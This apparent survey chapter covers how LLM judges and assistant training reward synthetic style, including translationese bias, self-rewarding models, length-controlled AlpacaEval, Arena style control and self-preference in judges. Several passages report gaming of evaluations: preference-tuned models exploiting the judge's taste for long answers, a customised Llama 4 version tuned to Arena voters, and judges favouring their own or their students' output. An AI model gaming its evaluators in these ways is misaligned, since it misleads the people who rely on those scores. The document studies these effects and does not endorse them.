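LLM judges may have a taste for translated text too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave judges pairs of responses to the same query. One was a human-written reference, and the other was the same reference after machine translation into another language and back. Because judges sometimes prefer whichever response comes first, each pair appeared in both orders. The measure of bias is

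S = M / C

where C is the number of pairs in which the judge chose the same text both times, and M is the number of those in which it chose the machine version. If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of them, S is 0.25.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on 200 items in each of 30 languages, ten with plentiful data, ten with a medium amount and ten with little. They report minimal bias in the languages with plentiful data and much more in those with little. On this scale, a judge that could not read a language and guessed at random would score about 0.5. A rise towards 0.5 in low-resource languages could therefore mean that the judge understands them poorly. Only scores above 0.5 show a preference for machine text.

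Another problem is that the test's "human-authored" references are mostly translations. They come from Belebele, a reading test with the same content in 122 language variants. Its passages are from Flores-200, where the non-English versions are human translations, and its questions and answers were also first written in English. So for nearly all the languages, the judge was comparing a human translation with a machine's reworking of that translation. The results can show that judges sometimes prefer machine translation to human translation, but not that they prefer translated text to text originally written in the language, which is what "translationese bias" would normally mean.

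Zhang and colleagues found that judges chose the machine version more often when its internal representation was closer to that of English, and when it was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, and a text that is easy to predict from its English version may also be clearer or more accurate, so a judge that prefers it is not necessarily making a mistake.

The paper's remedy, DIBJudge, fine-tunes a judge with two internal representations of the text. The judge bases its decision on the first. The second serves only during training, as a place to collect the two suspect properties. The training process minimises

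L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_disc

The first term penalises wrong judgements. The second compresses the first representation so that it keeps little beyond what is needed for the judgement. The third trains the second representation to capture predictability and closeness to English, and the fourth penalises any correlation between the two representations. The constants β, γ and λ set the relative weights of the terms.

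Zhang and colleagues tested DIBJudge on Belebele, Aya and the news-summary collection XL-Sum. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, XL-Sum and the human-annotated part of Aya were created directly in their own languages, so they better test whether judges prefer translated text to natural text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge lowered the bias score by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum, so the reduction is not limited to translated references.

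The correction did not make the judge less accurate. The next table shows how often three judges, all built on Qwen3-8B, picked the better of two responses. DIBJudge and mR3, an earlier multilingual judge, were trained on the same data.

| Judge | m-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | RewardBench (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| mR3 | 88.6% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
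| DIBJudge | 91.4% | 87.5% | 91.0% |

DIBJudge also showed less preference for long answers and for its own output, two biases that its training had not targeted.

The size of the original problem is less certain. In one of the paper's comparisons, the bias score was 0.247 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.083 with DIBJudge. A score of 0.247 means the uncorrected judge chose the human text in about three-quarters of its consistent decisions. It made many errors in favour of machine text but did not favour it overall.

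## How self-aligned assistants acquire a synthetic style

An assistant learns from pairs of instructions and answers, much as a translation system learns from pairs of source and target sentences. It learns to write like whoever wrote the answers, so it picks up a model's style if a model wrote them, but a human style if people wrote them and a model wrote only the instructions. Developers use both kinds of data for self-alignment, which means training an assistant largely on instructions, answers or ratings that the model itself produces. The ratings also affect style, because two influential rating prompts explicitly reward answers that read like an AI assistant's.

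### Instruction backtranslation

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took their idea from the back-translation of Sennrich and colleagues. They looked for web passages that could serve as answers and had a model write an instruction for each one. For a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, for example, the model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The steps are:

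1. Take 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset.
2. Fine-tune LLaMA, Meta's base model, on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the instruction from the answer.
3. Use this backward model to write instructions for 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages.
4. Fine-tune LLaMA on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal order, and have this second model rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
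5. Train a better model on the human-written pairs and the highest-rated new ones, use it to rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

The last selection contained 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve. On 805 test prompts, GPT-4 compared answers from the resulting assistant, Humpback, with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback had a win rate of 83.7%, against 71.8% for Guanaco, which used 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, and 62.7% for LIMA, which used 1,000 hand-picked ones. Human raters' preferences roughly agreed with GPT-4's.

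Selection was essential, since adding unselected web pairs did not improve the assistant. Yet the model was a poor judge of quality. It was tested on 250 pairs, a fifth of which an expert had labelled good. In the first round, only 44% of the pairs it chose were good, and it found just 9% of the good ones. In the second round, 52% of its choices were good, and it found 44% of the good ones.

The paper lists a wrong answer among its examples of improved mathematical reasoning. A man who jogs twice around a three-mile course in 45 minutes averages 8 miles per hour. The model trained only on human-written pairs answered 4, and the one also trained on web data answered 13.33.

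### Human text that resembles an assistant's

People wrote the answers in Humpback's web data, as they did in back-translated data. But the rating prompt lowers scores for some signs of human authorship. An answer that is helpful and complete gets only 3 out of 5 if it reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page, or contains personal experience. The final training set included only pairs that scored at least 4.5.

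The filter therefore favours human text that already resembles an assistant's writing. In the original back-translation experiments, Sennrich and colleagues picked their German sentences at random. The self-alignment paper does not measure how much selection narrowed the style of the answers. Their average length hardly changed, from 1,722 characters before selection to 1,663 after. The human-written Open Assistant answers averaged 1,072.

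Li, Yu and colleagues also added a system prompt, a sentence of general instructions, to every training example. For Open Assistant data it was "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant", and for web data "Answer with knowledge from web search". They describe this as similar to tagging synthetic data in machine translation and cite Caswell and colleagues. They tested the prompts like this:

| Prompts in training | Prompts at test time | Win rate |
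|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.0 ± 3.1 |
| One for each data source | None | 62.7 ± 3.1 |
| One for each data source | Assistant prompt | 62.7 ± 3.1 |
| One for each data source | Both prompts together | 66.5 ± 3.0 |

The best result came from a combination that never occurred in training. However, the standard errors are about three points, so this is weak evidence that the prompts helped.

The comparison with tagged back-translation is also fairly loose. Caswell and colleagues' tag has no meaning of its own, while Humpback's prompts are English phrases that the model could partly interpret before training. Translation systems did best on natural text without the tag, whereas Humpback did best with both prompts. In this respect, the prompts are more like the labels that Riley and colleagues used to request natural or translated French.

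### Answers written by a model

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write entire training examples, including the answers. They started with 175 human-written tasks. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight tasks, usually six by people and two by GPT-3, and asked for more. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, and a program removed instructions too similar to existing ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 82,439 examples, which covered 52,445 instructions.

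One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training on the generated data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score, which measures the wording an answer shares with a reference, from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 often produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the end of an answer, so much of the gain may come from learning the format of an answer.

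Self-Instruct resembles forward translation because a machine wrote the answers, but its instructions are synthetic too. (For classification tasks, GPT-3 listed the possible answers before writing inputs to fit them, but a one-word label has little style that could affect the input.) ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared, is closer to forward translation because people wrote the questions.

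The style that an assistant learns depends on which model wrote the answers. GPT-3 had no training as an assistant, and its answers in Self-Instruct averaged 19 words. Alpaca, an assistant from 2023, used the same method to generate instructions but took its answers from text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). OpenAI had already trained that model on human preferences. Alpaca's training is distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, and not strictly self-alignment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training open models on output from closed commercial ones as common practice.

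### Human answers rewritten by a model

In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) combined human content with a model's style. They generated instructions for web documents, as Humpback's developers had done, then had Meta's assistant Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite each document as a better answer. They prompted it to copy text where possible and try not to add facts, but also to make the answer read "as if written by an AI Assistant".

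One example starts from a single web sentence in which Apple announces that it has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. In the rewritten answer, Apple is "thrilled to announce" the purchase, Shazam has been a "game-changer", and the heads of both companies give enthusiastic quotes that the model made up.

Another example shows why human source text is still useful. Asked about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe, the rewriting model kept the web document's date of November 1990. Without the document, it gave the date as 1971 and invented a Grammy-winning recording.

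The researchers measured the change in style with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more similar. They compared each collection with answers that Llama-2-70B-chat had written to the same instructions without seeing the web text:

| Text compared with the model's own answers | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 0.034 |
| Rewritten web text | 0.340 |
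| Another sample of the model's own answers | 0.960 |

Rewriting brought the web text closer to the model's own style, but large differences remained. The number of different three-word sequences fell slightly, and the text was still much more varied than model-written answers. An automatic tagger found 8.3 topics and intentions per answer in the original web text and 6.6 after rewriting, compared with 4.4 to 5.2 in four datasets of mostly model-written answers.

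The effect on quality is much less clear. The next table gives win rates for 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The last two columns come from a newer test that uses a stronger opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and statistically corrects for answer length.

| Training answers | Over text-davinci-003, GPT-4 as judge | Over GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Over GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
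| Web text, filtered | 87.42 | 16.71 | 17.66 |
| Web text, rewritten | 90.52 | 17.44 | 21.54 |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 91.74 | 16.68 | 19.09 |
| Half as many, filtered and rewritten | 90.22 | 17.90 | 17.55 |
| Half as many, written by the model alone | 87.58 | 17.80 | 17.50 |

Rewriting the filtered text raised the win rate by 4.3 points in the original test. In the newer test, it made no difference with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and produced a small gain with Claude 3 Opus. The length correction doesn't explain the GPT-4 Turbo result, because the uncorrected rate also barely rose, from 11.90 to 12.07. Nguyen and colleagues leave the newer test out of their main results because they consider its differences too small to be significant.

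Scores on four fixed-answer tests of common sense, science and general knowledge all fell with rewriting, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The drops are small and may be noise, but the lack of improvement suggests that the gain in the original test came more from presentation than from knowledge. The paper has no human ratings that could settle this.

Later work shows that rewriting changes more than clarity. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to guess writers' traits from their texts. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns. A developer who has a model polish human answers may therefore lose some of the variety that made those answers worth collecting.

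### Models that rate their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model write the answers and judge them too. They first trained Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of how to rate answers. Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
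3. The same model rates every answer three times on a five-point scale, and a program averages the ratings.
4. The model trains on the best and worst answers as a pair, learning to make the best more likely and the worst less likely.

The first round used only the starting data. These are the results:

| Round | Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
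| 1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled while the answers became more than twice as long. (The paper gives no unit for length but probably means characters, since Open Assistant's human-written answers average 1,072 characters.) Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have contributed to the higher win rate, but they did not test answers of equal length.

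The rating prompt also rewards style directly. An answer gets a fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" and is direct, comprehensive and well organised. Such a preference can grow with each round, because the model that has learned to satisfy the prompt also writes and rates the next answers.

There is some evidence of real improvement. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, human raters increasingly preferred the later versions to a model trained only on human-written answers. But the raters were the researchers, and they could see which answers were longer. The model's ratings also agreed slightly more often with human rankings after each round, so it did not simply become a worse judge.

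Between rounds one and three, scores fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points on four of the five fixed-answer tests in the paper's main table and stayed level on the fifth, though the paper reports that the models mostly kept their abilities. The drop was 3.6 points on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The paper also found no improvement in win rate for mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model rate individual steps of a solution instead.

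The evaluation was not fully independent of the training. Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round by comparing answers using a prompt from AlpacaEval, an evaluation program, and GPT-4 used the same prompt for the head-to-head tests. The two models may share some preferences.

The original five-point prompt remained in use, for example in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). In a theoretical version of the method, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces the written rating with the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer:

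r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here x is the instruction, y is the answer and π is the current model. This reward favours the answers to which the model already assigns the highest probability, which could include those written in its habitual style. It can't explain the growth in length, though, because each added word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

### Research on synthetic style since 2025

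Recent studies give more direct evidence that models have recognisable styles and pass them on. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five assistants had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The patterns remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, so rewriting synthetic answers with a second model may not remove the traces of the first.

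*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a controlled test of whether smaller models inherit such patterns. The researchers trained copies of the same base models on answers from three different sources. Each copy tended to reproduce its own teacher's sentence patterns in both mathematics and conversation. The patterns remained when the researchers removed formatting markers specific to each teacher. Because the base models were the same, this is the best evidence here that synthetic answers transmit style.

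Synthetic answers also tend to be less varied. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model-written answers scored 79.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 89.2 for human answers. They were also about three times as long, but length is not a reliable sign of synthetic text. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of datasets, the web passages averaged 499 tokens (words or parts of words) and the ChatGPT answers from ShareGPT averaged 318.

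In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They had both kinds of model continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Detectors may simply be better at recognizing assistants' writing, but in all five genres, the assistants' text also had less word-for-word overlap than the base models' text with a large collection of text from before 2023.

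In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of OLMo 32B from successive stages of training continue published short stories. They measured how unevenly each story moved between topics, since human authors tend to stay with one subject and then change abruptly. For stories from the *New Yorker*, unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below it after training on example answers, and about 22% below it at the end of training. The first drop after the base model may partly reflect a change in prompting, because only the later versions received a chat instruction.

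Neither comparison can show how much of the change comes from synthetic answers, because post-training also includes learning from preferences and other rewards. Li, Zhu and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design which data or rewards caused the change.

Developers have also started to treat the style of synthetic instructions as a problem. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) presents a model that rewrites machine-written user messages to sound more human. It learns from machine-written messages paired with their human originals, similar to how Freitag, Caswell and Roy trained their German post-editor.

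Realistic instructions seem to help even when a model writes all the answers. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer equal numbers of instructions from several datasets, then trained smaller models on the results. Human questions from ShareGPT worked better than instructions generated from web text, even when limited to a similar length. The questions also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

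### How the parts correspond to translation

In the next table, "inferred" marks a comparison that is based on the structure of the data and does not appear in any of these papers. The comparison for the reference text is the weakest because an LLM judge, unlike BLEU, can score an answer higher than the one it is compared with even when the two look nothing alike. The standard of style therefore depends more on the rating prompt's description of a good assistant than on any reference text.

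| Part | In assistant training | Counterpart in translation | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic input | Model-written instruction for a human-written web text | Machine-made source sentence in back-translation | Li, Yu and colleagues |
| Label for the data source | Separate system prompts for human-written pairs and web data | Tag in tagged back-translation | Li, Yu and colleagues |
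| Synthetic output | Model-written answer, as in Self-Instruct or ShareGPT | Machine-made target sentence in forward translation | Inferred |
| Rewritten output | Web text that a model has reworded as an answer | Natural text after machine translation into another language and back | Inferred |
| Reference | Opponent's answer, together with the rating prompt's description of a good answer | Human reference translation | Inferred, and only approximate |
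| Judge | LLM judge that compares or rates answers | BLEU or a learned metric | Inferred |
| Judge that also selects training data | Humpback's filter and self-rewarding training | Metric interference | Inferred |

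## How much style raises the judged quality of assistants

Presentation alone can greatly change an assistant's score. On one widely used automatic test, GPT-4 Turbo won 23% of comparisons when researchers asked it for concise answers and 64% when they asked for detailed ones. Judges can also favour models trained on the judges' own output. The undeserved share of this credit is harder to determine, because long and well-organised answers are often better.

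### Imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the models came close to its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, including conversations from ShareGPT. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Judging by GPT-4 showed the same trends.

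Tests with fixed answers gave a very different result. These are scores on the factual test Natural Questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad collection also did not make the models better at exam questions or programming. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second try, 83%. GPT-4 classified 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before training and 98% after it.

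One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method for training a system by reward. The imitation model's answer had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, like ChatGPT's. But it incorrectly described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when the method has no critic. A crowd worker without training in the subject would be unlikely to notice the error.

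Style does not explain the whole gap between the ratings and the tests. LLaMA often failed to follow instructions before fine-tuning, and the imitation models stayed on task, which is a real improvement. The raters also saw different questions from those in the tests, and none about programming. Natural Questions counts only exact matches as correct, so a model trained to chat may lose points for putting a correct name in a sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the tests in this way. But such a conflict is unlikely to explain why the imitation models score so far below ChatGPT, which is also conversational.

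A later study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of tests that measure alignment more concretely.

### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval is the automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo's win rate moved from 23% to 64%. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the aim is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. The method fits a regression to the judge's choices:

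P(judge prefers m) = logistic( θₘ − θ_b + φₘ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The first part, θₘ − θ_b, is their general difference in quality. In the second part, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φₘ is the strength of the length effect for this model. Because tanh flattens out, each further paragraph has less effect. In the last part, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

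The researchers get the corrected win rate by setting d to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. In an invented example, θₘ − θ_b is −0.6, φₘ is 0.8, and the difficulty term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. This offsets the −0.6 quality term, so the judge prefers the model about half the time. If the answers are equally long, only the −0.6 remains and the probability falls to 35%.

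To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models for answers that were as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for the concise, ordinary and detailed versions, in that order.

| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
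| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

The correction removes almost all of the effect for Mixtral, but GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still score eight points below its ordinary ones. Either some length bias remains, or the concise answers left out something useful.

The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The models that fell furthest were mostly open models tuned on preferences. One based on Mistral, with answers more than twice as long as that GPT-4's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

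The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that length had influenced the judge more than it influenced the voters. It doesn't establish that the corrected score is free of style effects, since the voters may also have responded to style.

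### Formatting, tone and the Llama 4 case

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "go-to leaderboard" for ranking the most capable systems. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to please its voters.

In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looks at its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and notes that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A refusal is a difference in substance, so formatting was probably not the whole explanation.

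LMSYS, the group that then ran the Arena, took up the same puzzle in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced style control. The idea resembles the length correction. In outline, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … )

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, such as length or the amount of markdown (the code for headings, bold type and lists). Each γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. The controlled leaderboard ranks models by their β values, which are their strengths after allowing for style. When LMSYS controlled for length and markdown, the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji count and sentiment, which was rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

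A dispute in April 2025 showed how much an Arena ranking could depend on the version a developer entered. Meta's announcement of Llama 4, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second, but according to The Decoder it fell to fifth with style control, and testers were reporting large differences between its performance on the Arena and Maverick's elsewhere. LMArena then said, in a post reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd according to a social-media post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

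Style control lowered the customised version by three places, while the released version stood 30 places below it. If the two versions had differed only in presentation, and style control had removed every effect of presentation, the customised one should have fallen about as far, so at least one of these conditions failed. Meta's tuning may also have improved the content of the answers, or it may have changed their tone in ways that length and markdown don't capture. Ranks are also a crude measure, because a few rating points can separate many models. It is unclear, too, whether the 32nd place was with or without style control.

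### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference means that an LLM judge scores its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. High marks for its own work aren't enough to prove it, because the judge may simply be the better writer. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared LLM scores with human ones. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and trained annotators rated every answer on six qualities, including completeness, correctness and faithfulness to the source text. The same nine models then rated all the answers. A regression describes each judge's scores:

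judge's score = aⱼ + βⱼ × (human score) + γⱼ × (own answer) + λ × (answer from the same family) + η + error

The constant aⱼ accounts for how lenient or strict judge j is overall, and βⱼ measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. "Own answer" is 1 when judge j wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ measures self-preference. Similarly, λ measures any preference for other models from the same developer, and η adjusts for which of the six qualities the judge was rating.

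The estimates differed in sign as well as size. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores, especially for faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

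These effects are small in absolute terms. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference they measured. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a shift of that size could change how two strong models rank.

Noise in the human ratings could explain some of the pattern. If annotators miss part of a strong model's advantage, a fair judge that detects it will appear to favour that model, which counts as self-preference when the model is judging its own writing. The opposite happens to a weak model such as Llama 3 8B. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low (0.28), although all three gave the same rating in 81% of cases. The results stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with average scores from judges outside each model's family, which makes noise a less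 likely explanation.

### Judges that prefer their students

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

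Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i against the student of model j. For each student, the researchers compare the verdict of its own teacher with the average of both teachers' verdicts:

bias(i) = (W(i, i) − A) / A, where A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

The leakage score is the average of bias(i) and bias(j). If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The table shows scores averaged over the two tests.

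| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues call the problem widespread, but the last row is practically zero for both kinds of student, so shared origin alone was not enough to cause it. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judge answers similarly and Gemini judges them differently. The score also measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, not which judge is more accurate.

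The rest of the study mostly used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage rose with the share of synthetic answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. When a student wrote the training answers for a second student, the original teachers' leakage score was still 19% to 22%. The score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 2.8% with older related models.

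The score depended heavily on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices, and to −2.7% when the teacher's answers were used as examples in the student's prompt rather than as training data.

To test the role of style, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For this they replaced Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 as a judge. These are the leakage scores:

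| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Without the original style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Without the original formatting | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Without the original wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style nearly halved the leakage for one pair of judges and cut it by about a fifth for the other. These categories overlap, and any rewriting makes both students' texts read more like Qwen's. That may be why even changing the wording, which the paper describes as a minor help, cut the first pair's score by more than a third. Style evidently accounts for part of the preference, but the experiment can't measure exactly how much.

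The judges seem to respond to these traits without identifying their source. They did little better than guessing when asked to pick out their own students' answers, while a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time.

Dubois and colleagues found a smaller practical effect among leading models. When three judges scored the same five models, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo and 28.2% from Claude 3 Opus. But Mistral Large also scored the other models leniently, and all three judges ranked the five in the same order.

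### Attempts to correct the judge

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, compares ways to make LLM judges less biased. The style test used 50 answers, each written once with markdown and once as plain prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders. A score of 1 means a judge always chose markdown, −1 that it always chose prose, and 0 that it had no preference overall. A similar test paired 50 short answers with padded versions that were meant to add no facts.

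| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Which answer came first, a common worry in earlier research, hardly mattered (0.04 at most).

People might prefer markdown too, so two annotators judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence for a human standard because one of the annotators was Soumik, the two agreed on only 53% of pairs, and with only 60 choices the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 70%. The highest rates among the judges are still well above that range.

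The most successful correction had the judge score each answer against a list of criteria, reason step by step, and then repeat the process with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons that people had also judged, this raised Claude's agreement with the human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama's from 65.0% to 69.5%. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear gain. Soumik reports in some places that three improvements remain significant after adjusting for multiple tests, and in others that two do. The main regression supports three, and a simpler paired test supports two.

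But the same method barely changed the preference for markdown. Claude's score went from 0.68 to 0.73, Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.74 and Llama's from 0.40 to 0.35. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the preference more, with scores of 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini Pro. A judge can therefore agree with people much more often while still rewarding formatting as strongly as before, and developers who check only its overall agreement would miss this.

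Reasoning also helped when the worse answer was superficially appealing. On 200 pairs built that way, it raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. Swapping the order of the answers without reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because swapping produced ties in cases that had a clear winner.

Li, Sun and colleagues tried to correct for shared origin and checked the results against human verdicts. GPT-4 judged pairs in which one answer came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which had learned from OpenAI models. It wrongly chose that answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference to 15.6, and adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers should have reduced it if style were the main cause, but the difference was still 18.7. This seems to conflict with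 the rewriting experiment, although the two used different judges, models and measures.

### Length and structure as merit

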